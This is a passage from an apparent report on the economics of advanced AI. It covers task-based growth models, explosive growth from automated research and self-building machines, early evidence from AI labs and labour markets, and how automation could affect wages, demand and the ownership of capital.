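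Two things happen at once. When half the tasks become free, twice as many people work on each of the others, which doubles output. The unlimited supply of the free tasks also partly makes up for the scarcity of the rest, and this doubles output again. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, only the extra workers help, so output rises 2 times when half the tasks are free and 10 times when nine tenths are. In general, if a share *b* of tasks becomes free, output is multiplied by

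[1/(1 − *b*)]^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

| Share of tasks that become free | Fixed proportions (*σ* = 0) | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the last tasks raises output the most. When *σ* is 0.5, automating the first of the ten tasks raises output by 23%, while automating the ninth quadruples it. Automating the tenth removes the last limit set by human labour, and output then depends on how many machines there are. The gains from automating early tasks are therefore a poor guide to the gains from automating the last ones.

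The model can also produce steady growth. If *σ* is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year. Two centuries of fairly constant growth are therefore compatible with continuous automation, but they don't show that growth would stay constant if machines took over the remaining tasks faster.

These gains assume that workers can move to any task at once, but a claims handler can't become an electrician in a week. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate the gain if nobody moves and the other tasks continue as before. With *σ* at 0.5, output only doubles when tasks that account for half of all costs become free, and rises tenfold when they account for nine tenths.

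Jones and Tonetti base their examples on actual shares of the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of output, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if *σ* is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if it is 0.3. The effect would be larger if AI did an unlimited amount of all the mental work that people could do from a computer, which by their estimate makes up a third of output. Output would then rise by just under a fifth with *σ* at 0.3, and more than triple with *σ* at 0.75. The dispute about growth therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured for an economy run largely by AI.

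### Machines that make more machines

Explosive growth means growth many times faster than the few per cent a year of the last two centuries. Trammell and Korinek describe two ways AI could cause it. In one, machines become able to do all the work of production, including building more machines.

Today a firm that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines could replace people in every task, output would be

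*Y* = *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*,

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are how much each produces. If output consists of machines, *A* is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 0.5 and the owners use two fifths of what the machines make to expand the stock. Ignoring wear, the number of machines grows by 20% a year and multiplies about sixfold in ten years, while an economy growing at 2% expands by 22%. No further invention is necessary. If engineers also keep raising *A*, the growth rate itself rises.

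Natural resources could slow this process. In a model by Trammell and Korinek with a fixed input such as land, which machines can partly but not fully replace, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to everything except machines. If a third of income goes to machines and technology improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replaced all labour, leaving land as the only fixed input with a 5% share of income, the same rate of technological progress would make output grow by 20% a year.

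They consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income, and human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. But using much more energy would require new power stations, and new factories take years to build. The formula gives a long-run growth rate and is little help in estimating the speed of the transition.

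As an economy grows and labour becomes more expensive, machines that once cost too much become worth buying. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect work to be fully automated eventually if that is possible at any price, even without sudden advances in AI.

### Research that feeds on itself

The other way is automated research. New ideas make an economy more productive, and a more productive economy can pay for more research. Whether this speeds up growth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A standard equation for the growth rate of technology is

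*g* = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for others. *β* (beta) measures how much harder each further 1% improvement becomes as technology advances.

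When machines do the research, effort can grow with the economy instead of being limited by the number of people. If people still have to produce ordinary goods, doubling the level of technology roughly doubles output, and so doubles the number of machines available for research. Growth then speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, doubling technology doubles research effort but makes further progress eight times as hard, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was. If *β* were 0.2 instead, progress would become only 15% harder, and the growth rate would rise by about 74%.

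If machines also do much of the work of production, technology has a larger effect. Better technology raises output, the economy invests some of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. Let *α* (alpha) be the percentage by which output rises when the number of machines rises by 1%. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that research then feeds on itself when

*λ* / (1 − *α*) > *β*.

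With *λ* at 1 and *β* at 3, the two sides are equal when *α* is two thirds. Doubling technology then leads to eight times as many machines, which exactly cancels the eightfold increase in difficulty. Growth accelerates if *α* is above two thirds, but today *α* is closer to a third.

Those values of *λ* and *β* give a ratio of one third. Trammell and Korinek cite a similar estimate for the whole American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. On that estimate, automated research alone would not cause explosive growth. But the ratio differs widely between industries. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software, though these figures leave out the contribution of research in other fields. AI research could therefore accelerate even if research in general did not.

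Automating research could also cause a temporary burst of growth. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, the Nvidia chips installed by early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate everything else.

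Automating most work might not make economic growth explode, for several reasons. Many experiments have to be done in order, so a million extra researchers might not finish them much sooner. Research also needs information from hospitals, factories and other physical settings, which grow more slowly than computing power. Firms may invest less if they expect a rival to make each invention obsolete within months. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which any one of these limits keeps growth from exploding.

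### Why the forecasts differ

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth, about ten times today's rate, if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. An AI system that could do every office job but could not wire a house or care for a patient might not be enough. They also report an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson, who studies the speed of AI progress, of a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

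*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea equation to several kinds of research that reinforce each other. For example, better chips make software research more productive, and better software helps with chip design. Higher output also funds more research of every kind. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

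No real economy could produce an infinite amount, so some limit that the equations leave out would have to stop growth from accelerating. The six-year figure also applies only if AI has already automated all software research, which is the hardest part to forecast. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, so the figure depends on that pace too.

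Jones and Tonetti use a model in which growth can also explode, but they get much slower growth. They studied American industries since 1950 and estimated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They then simulated future growth with *σ* at 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and the average person is 13% richer in 2060 than if growth had stayed constant.

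In another simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, exceeds 6% by 2030, and becomes infinite around 2060. Even in this extreme case, the explosion takes decades because tasks still done by people limit output until the last of them is automated.

Long-run growth depends on whether any human tasks remain. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, the two paths are almost identical for 75 years, so no one could tell from several decades of ordinary growth which path the economy was on.

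Some of the historical measurements are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast firms had automated each industry by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and say the numbers may change.

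Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti report his estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, or under 1% in total. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in that time. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's assumptions and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year. Both estimates cover a single decade and AI much like today's, so they are not forecasts of superintelligence's effects.

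*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay by an individual writer, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, the tasks that limit growth until machines can do them. Both sides accept that growth would accelerate if machines could do everything. AI researchers tend to expect machines to reach the last tasks within years, while Jones and Tonetti base their main forecast on the pace of automation over the last 70 years. Relying on that history is the better method if AI resembles earlier machines, but it would be misleading if general-purpose AI could take over many different tasks at once, which no earlier machine could do.

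### Evidence from AI research

AI companies are the best place to look for an early acceleration, because their workers already use the most capable systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and a product greater than 1 means that it could.

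1. The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1.
2. The response of research to AI is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one unit. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Opus 4.7, its predecessor.
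3. The response of AI to efficiency is how much the index rises when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate this number at about 6.5.

Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, a one-unit improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 units since early 2025, when its benefit to engineers was uncertain. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four, so each unit raised productivity by roughly 9%. That makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating by itself. At 15% a unit, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

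Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold gain an overestimate, so 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. But they also think the benefit of each unit is rising, so the effect at the end could be much larger than the average over all 16 units. Their figure for research effort predates the recent surge in AI use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and don't rule out an acceleration soon.

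*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more confidently that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests years of progress could then happen in months. The two papers are compatible because an effect that is too weak now could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

AI research also has weak links. Suppose training a model consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI eliminates the computing needed for the first step, training needs half as much in total, but further improvements to that step achieve nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such advances to come in spurts. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and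 similar work rather than final training runs. If more ideas require more experiments, a shortage of chips could slow even a very large team of AI researchers.

An acceleration could also be limited to a few fields. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to improve rapidly in such fields than to improve equally at everything. In that case, AI could produce many new proofs and faster software while hospitals and building sites changed slowly, and economic output would rise much less than AI test scores.

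Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between activity and progress. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Its engineers were also merging far more code than before, but it found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. Both results make sense if the slow parts of research are choosing what to try, running experiments and judging the results.

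### Evidence from the wider economy

Software development offers a broader test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures describe the same developers, the task model can reproduce them. With *σ* at 0.5, a 180% increase in coding raises releases by 30% if coding accounts for about 36% of the cost of a release. The other costs would include testing, design and agreeing on what to build. This calculation doesn't prove the model right, since a different value of *σ* would give a different share, but it shows that a large gain in one task can be consistent with a small gain in the final product.

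Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Ivan Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate, but well below what explosive growth would require.

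Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to national output as small compared with its measured abilities. National statistics are slow to show AI's effect because they miss free services and cannot easily separate AI from other influences on productivity, but they would still show explosive growth if it were happening. The evidence so far fits the weak-link account of the present, but it cannot show what would happen once machines could do the remaining tasks.

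### What losing the automated tasks would cost

The same equations give a rough estimate of dependence. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the weak-link forecasts, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can be very costly. His example is an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An outage or a ban could also break a link.

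In the earlier example, unlimited software raised American output by about 2%. The table uses the same formula to show how output would change if the country lost some of its software instead, while all other work continued as before.

| Amount of software work still done | Change in output, *σ* = 0.5 | Change in output, *σ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% | +1% |
| Half | −2% | −3% |
| One tenth | −15% | −51% |
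| One hundredth | −66% | −95% |
| None | −100% | −100% |

An industry's share of output is therefore a poor measure of how much an economy depends on it. Software makes up a small share of output partly because it is cheap and plentiful. Economists expect modest gains from AI because *σ* is low, but a low *σ* also implies very large losses if AI stops working.

The bottom rows should not be taken literally. Economists estimate *σ* from gradual changes in ordinary times, and nobody knows whether the same value applies when 99% of a task disappears. People could postpone some work, use paper records or do without the less important services. They would also find more substitutes over time, so *σ* would probably be lower on the first day of an outage than after a year.

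How much output an economy would lose if its machines stopped depends on how well people could take over the work. In the economy with ten tasks, machines do nine and 100 people do the tenth, so output is 1,000. If every machine stopped and the workers could return at once to their old jobs with their old skills, output would fall to 10, its level before automation. Each day without the machines, the economy would lose as much output as it used to produce in 99 days. If the workers had become only half as good at the nine tasks they gave up, output would fall to about 5.3, leaving the economy poorer than if it had never automated.

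A partial failure could do almost as much damage. Suppose the machines stop doing just one of the nine automated tasks. If all 100 workers can do it, half of them switch to it and output falls to 250. If only ten can do it, output falls to 90. If nobody can, output falls to zero, even though the machines still do the other eight tasks perfectly.

In their growth model, Jones and Tonetti assume that a task never goes back to people once machines have taken it over, which is reasonable for studying changes over decades. They also estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. That estimate covers only the growth the country would have missed. Losing machines that people already rely on could do much more damage, because the old workers and tools have gone.

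Rapid growth would raise the cost of stopping a dangerous system, so the rule given earlier would require a higher probability of disaster to justify stopping it. But growth would also make precautions easier to afford. If ten of the 100 workers spent one day in ten practising one of the automated tasks, output would fall by 1%, from 1,000 to 990. If the machines then failed at that task, output would be 90 instead of zero.

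## What would happen to jobs, wages and ownership

Automation lowers wages by taking over work that people were paid to do, but it also raises them by making other goods and services plentiful, which increases demand for the work people still do. Which effect is larger depends on how many tasks people keep and how many machines there are. If machines could do every task, the upward effect on wages would disappear, and most income would go to whoever owned the machines.

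### Why automation can raise or lower wages

The economy of ten tasks and 100 workers, used earlier to explain growth, shows both effects. Suppose it also has 400 machines, each of which does as much work in a day as one person, but only on automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution is again 0.5, and the wage before automation is set at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Output with 400 machines | Labour share with 400 machines | Wage with 400 machines | Wage with 4,000 machines |
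|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 15 | 98% | 151 | 156 |
| 5 | 32 | 80% | 256 | 381 |
| 8 | 50 | 20% | 100 | 1,276 |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 100 | 100 |

In an economy with ten tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines, if machines do five of the tasks, each of those tasks gets 80 machines, while each human task gets only 20 workers. Human work is scarce, so firms pay well for it. If machines do eight tasks, each of those gets 50 machines, and each of the two human tasks gets 50 workers. Human work is then no longer scarce, and firms pay a worker only what they pay to use a machine.

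Building more machines makes human labor scarce again. With 4,000 machines and two tasks left for people, the wage is almost 13 times its original level. But if machines can do all ten tasks, the wage stays at 100 however many machines there are.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one version of the model, people always keep some tasks, and each year machines take over a fixed share of the other tasks that people still do. With the paper's chosen values, wages grow by 2% a year if that share is 1%. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when the share is 9%, and is slower at higher shares. If the share is above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. Faster automation therefore helps workers only up to a point, though the exact thresholds depend on how productive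 the machines are.

They also simulate two scenarios in which machines eventually do every task. If this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The starting values imply that wages fall by nearly two thirds, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first and begin to recover around the ninth year, once owners have built enough machines to make human work scarce again, but that may be too late for workers who lost their jobs in the first year.

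A scarce input such as land or energy makes the outlook for wages worse. Suppose machines can do every task, and land receives a tenth of all income. If the total number of workers and machines grows tenfold, output rises about eightfold, but the wage falls by 21% because each worker or machine has less land to work with. Land rents also rise about eightfold, so an hour's pay rents only a tenth as much land as before. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed input eventually lowers wages even if people always keep some tasks. In their simulation, wages peak after about ten years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

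Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but society would give up a growing share of output.

### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the task model to the American economy over the next few years. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, with a disclaimer that the paper's views are not necessarily the company's.

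The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, such as builders and electricians, do work that AI does not directly affect. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it saves, and how much of that use is automation rather than augmentation. Displaced cognitive workers then look for jobs, often in the other group, where they are at a disadvantage.

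In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do 30% of the tasks that people did before AI, and firms use it for 40% of that work, so AI does 12% of the total. AI cuts the cost of the work it does by about 36%. Labour accounts for 60% of national income, so productivity across the economy rises by about 3%. GDP rises by more than that, because firms also invest in more capital.

| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
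|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
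| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, electricians and builders do very well because their work becomes scarce in a much richer economy. Cognitive workers earn slightly less than they did in 2026, and more than a fifth of their jobs are gone. Total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers receive a smaller share of a larger output. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

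The effect on wages depends heavily on how readily investors supply more capital. If they supply as much as firms want at today's rate of return, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 30% higher than without AI. If they are much more reluctant than Korinek and colleagues assume, capital is scarce, the gains go to its owners, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI.

The outcome also depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages for cognitive work could fall at once, they would be 42% lower than without AI, but hardly any extra cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

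Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Their starting figures imply that AI did about 1.4% of American work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Because the three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, today's small effects cannot show which one the country is following.

The model leaves out several things that could change its results. It doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the large gains of electricians and builders, or the possibility that unemployed people spend less and cause further job losses. It also omits politics, financial crises and catastrophic risks. It assumes that an office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, although real workers usually lose pay when they change occupation. The model may also understate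 growth, because it leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight kinds of work, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They then entered the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every part into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%.

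About 30% of survey respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time. Just over half thought that by 2030 AI could run a small online business with no employees. These are the expectations of the public, who have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

### Evidence from the labour market so far

In a 2026 Wall Street Journal survey, prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI had already reduced employment, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Jason Furman judged the overall effect to be "small to zero". David Autor expected effects within five to ten years. Michael Strain pointed out that real wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, so a technology that makes workers richer can take a generation to do so.

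Employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, compared with 4.5% in the whole of 2025. But total employment grew that month. Companies may also blame AI for job cuts to avoid admitting to weak sales or over-hiring, so these figures are better evidence of how companies explain layoffs than of what caused them.

The clearest warning sign is falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development. In a 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to estimate a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs. They found that older workers in the same occupations had fared better.

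AI is a plausible cause, because it can do much of the routine work that firms used to give beginners. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring after expanding too fast during the pandemic. Firms that want to shrink often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which also hurts the young most. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firms, which helps to rule out causes that affect a whole firm equally, but not causes that affect only its junior programmers.

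Windfall Trust also reports mixed findings on AI and employment. Ramp and Revelio Labs found that firms adopting AI increased employment, including of junior staff. That could be because AI helps firms grow, or because growing firms adopt it sooner. Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim found that start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer staff than other start-ups, with fewer managers and beginners. A firm that adopts AI can therefore add jobs even if its new competitors need fewer people.

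AI can also change pay without changing the number of jobs. Korinek and colleagues describe research by Autor and Thompson on how pay depends on which parts of a job a machine takes over. Pay rises if the machine takes over the simple parts, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and falls if it takes over the expert parts, because more people can do what remains. In the insurance office, software that filled in forms would raise the value of an experienced claims handler, while software that judged difficult claims would lower it.

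Whatever its cause, a decline in jobs for beginners leaves fewer people learning to do the work without AI.

### Wages when computing can replace anyone

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must increase for growth to continue, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy or food, while supplementary work might include live performance and hospitality. He concludes that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

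A worker's wage depends on the cost of the computing that could replace her. Suppose an AI system needs £20 of computing to do what an accountant does in an hour. No firm will pay her more than £20 an hour, even if the economy grows a hundredfold. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because employing her frees computing worth £20 for use elsewhere. The same limit applies to supplementary work, since a firm would automate a worker's job if she cost more than the computing.

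As computing grows, the labour share approaches zero, though by Restrepo's figures this could take a while. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If AI used computing only as efficiently as the brain, and capacity doubled every ten months, as it recently has for AI chips, computers would catch up in 14 to 19 years. Workers' share of income could then be at most half. A more efficient AI would reach that point sooner.

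Wages could fall gradually or suddenly as automation spreads. If computing is scarce, firms automate a job only when it becomes worthwhile, so people have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and firms lack only a better algorithm, they can automate a job as soon as someone discovers how. Workers with no other task to move to then lose the extra pay they had earned because they were scarce.

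*We Won't be Missed* claims that living standards would no longer depend on human work. Two papers dispute this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, can take far more computing than mathematics. If essential physical tasks need enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time and continue to receive a substantial share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of results is the bottleneck, and that people will also be needed to set goals and take legal responsibility.

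Physical work looks like better protection for wages than checking AI's work, at least for a few decades. Checking protects wages only while people can do it well and someone requires it. At the software company described earlier, human review declined as soon as AI increased the workload. But high wages in physical jobs would give firms a strong reason to automate them. Windfall Trust describes a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia in which people who do the remaining tasks produce the data that machines later learn from. In the model, these people's wages hold up in the short run but stagnate in the long run, unless new kinds of work appear that machines cannot learn to do from data on related tasks.

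### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

Herbert Simon argued that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a robot can settle 200 insurance claims or inspect four roofs, while a person can settle two claims or inspect one roof. The robot is better at both jobs, but each roof it inspects takes time in which it could have settled 50 claims. A person who inspects a roof gives up only two. As long as robots are scarce, the insurer should have them settle claims and pay people to inspect roofs.

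The inspector checks one roof an hour, which saves the insurer a quarter of an hour of robot time. If a robot costs £80 an hour to rent, the insurer will pay her up to £20 an hour. If firms build so many robots that the rent falls to £8, it will pay her no more than £2. She would still have a comparative advantage in inspecting roofs, and the insurer would still hire her at £2 an hour, but she may need £6 an hour to live on.

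Cheap robots would also make many goods cheaper, so £2 might buy more than it does now. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would be no poorer. If some of them moved to a separate zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would earn their old wages, so the wider economy must be paying them at least that much. Any one worker could still lose. The argument also assumes that the zone has everything it needs. If its workers need land or energy, they must outbid AI companies for it, and they might produce less than before.

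Restrepo thinks this exception is limited, because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if wages fell, the total of wages and payments for land and other scarce resources would still rise. A worker whose wages fell would benefit from those payments only if she owned some of those resources.

The decline of horses shows how a worker can have a comparative advantage and still be unable to earn a living. Bostrom used the comparison, as the economist Wassily Leontief had in the 1980s. After farmers bought tractors, horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was worth less than the cost of their feed and stabling. Growing the feed also took up land that farmers could use for something else. Owners therefore stopped breeding horses.

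The comparison with horses is weaker in other respects. Horses could do only a few kinds of work, while people have moved from farms to factories and then to offices, although this adaptability matters less if machines can learn each new job as quickly as people can. Some customers will also pay more for a human musician or nurse, whereas few people cared whether a horse delivered their coal. Most importantly, people can receive income from property and pass laws to share it, and horses could do neither. The comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about wages but a poor prediction of how people would live.

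### Could automation leave nobody to buy the output?

In February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, in which James van Geelen and Alap Shah describe a recession caused by automation. They presented it as a scenario, not a forecast. In it, AI agents replace well-paid office workers, who then spend less and take gig work, which pushes down other workers' wages. Some can no longer pay their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and American share prices fall by 38%. Output keeps growing in the official statistics, but little of the income reaches consumers, a gap van Geelen and Shah call "Ghost GDP". Millions of people viewed the paper, news reports blamed it for a fall in technology and financial shares, and critics attacked its economics.

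In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and ten owners, who eat fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day. When machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

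His simplest model has one equation:

output = basic spending / (1 − *m*).

Basic spending is what people buy whatever their income, and *m* is the share of each extra pound of income that they spend. Output equals basic spending divided by (1 − *m*). In this example, workers spend 90p of each extra pound and owners spend 20p. When workers receive 60% of income, *m* is 0.62, and basic spending of 38 gives an output of 100. If the workers' share falls to 5%, *m* falls to 0.235, and output falls to about 52 even if lower prices raise basic spending to 40.

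Imas doubts that this would happen, noting that people have repeatedly found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. The labour share at which output starts to fall depends on how much basic spending rises as goods get cheaper. If spending rises only from 38 to 40, output falls once the labour share drops below 57%, which would already happen in the substantial scenario for 2030. If spending doubles, the labour share would have to drop below 6%.

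The equation also assumes that nobody spends the money owners save. Normally banks lend it to firms, which spend it on buildings and machines. In a fuller version, Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to make up for the workers' lost spending. If interest rates could not fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output would drop to about 37.

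There is no shortage of things to invest in at present. In 2026 AI companies wanted more capital than they had, and borrowed heavily to build data centres. The model by Korinek and colleagues also predicts that AI will raise the return on capital, whereas a shortage of things to invest in would lower it. A slump in demand is easier to imagine if AI investment crashed and firms stopped building data centres when many people had already lost their jobs. Governments and central banks have ways to fight such a slump, so it need not last.

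Automation could also shrink an economy gradually. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, automation lowers the wages of the young, who then save less. The stock of machines and buildings shrinks, and later generations are poorer even though technology has improved. This result depends on most savings coming from wages, which would be less true if wealthy owners kept reinvesting their profits.

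A permanent fall in output therefore requires several unlikely things at once. But output can grow while most people become poorer, as Imas also points out, so even if output did not collapse, we would know little about how they were living.

### Who would own the machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would make inequality grow without natural limit. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because owners who accumulated more machines needed more people to work with them, so wages rose and each machine earned less. They expect his argument to hold in a future where machines can work without people.

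In the economy with ten tasks, suppose machines can do eight of the tasks and the number of machines grows from 400 to 4,000. Workers' total income rises from 10 to 128. The machine owners' income rises only from 40 to 51, because the rent on each machine falls by 87%. If machines can do all ten tasks, the same growth raises the owners' income from 40 to 400 and leaves workers' income at 10.

Differences in saving then widen the gap between owners. Suppose one family has £10 million and another has £100,000, and both earn 8% a year. The rich family spends a fifth of its return and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 6.4% a year. The other family has no wages and must spend its whole return of £8,000. After 30 years the rich family is more than 600 times as wealthy as the other, up from 100 times at the start. Today the second family could save some of its wages and narrow the gap.

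The argument depends on machines replacing people almost completely. If essential physical tasks stay with people, as *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* suggests, more machines still raise wages, and the old limit on inequality remains. The evidence to 2026 can't settle this, since no economy has come close to full automation.

Wealth also spreads in ways that a simple calculation leaves out. Rich people make bad investments, divide their estates among heirs and give money away. Ordinary savers own part of the AI industry through their pension funds. But pension savings are unequal too, and a saver who loses her job early may have to sell her shares before most of the growth arrives.

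Competition between AI companies would benefit customers by stopping any one company from charging very high prices. But owners would still earn the ordinary return on their machines, and in a fully automated economy that return would make up nearly all income.

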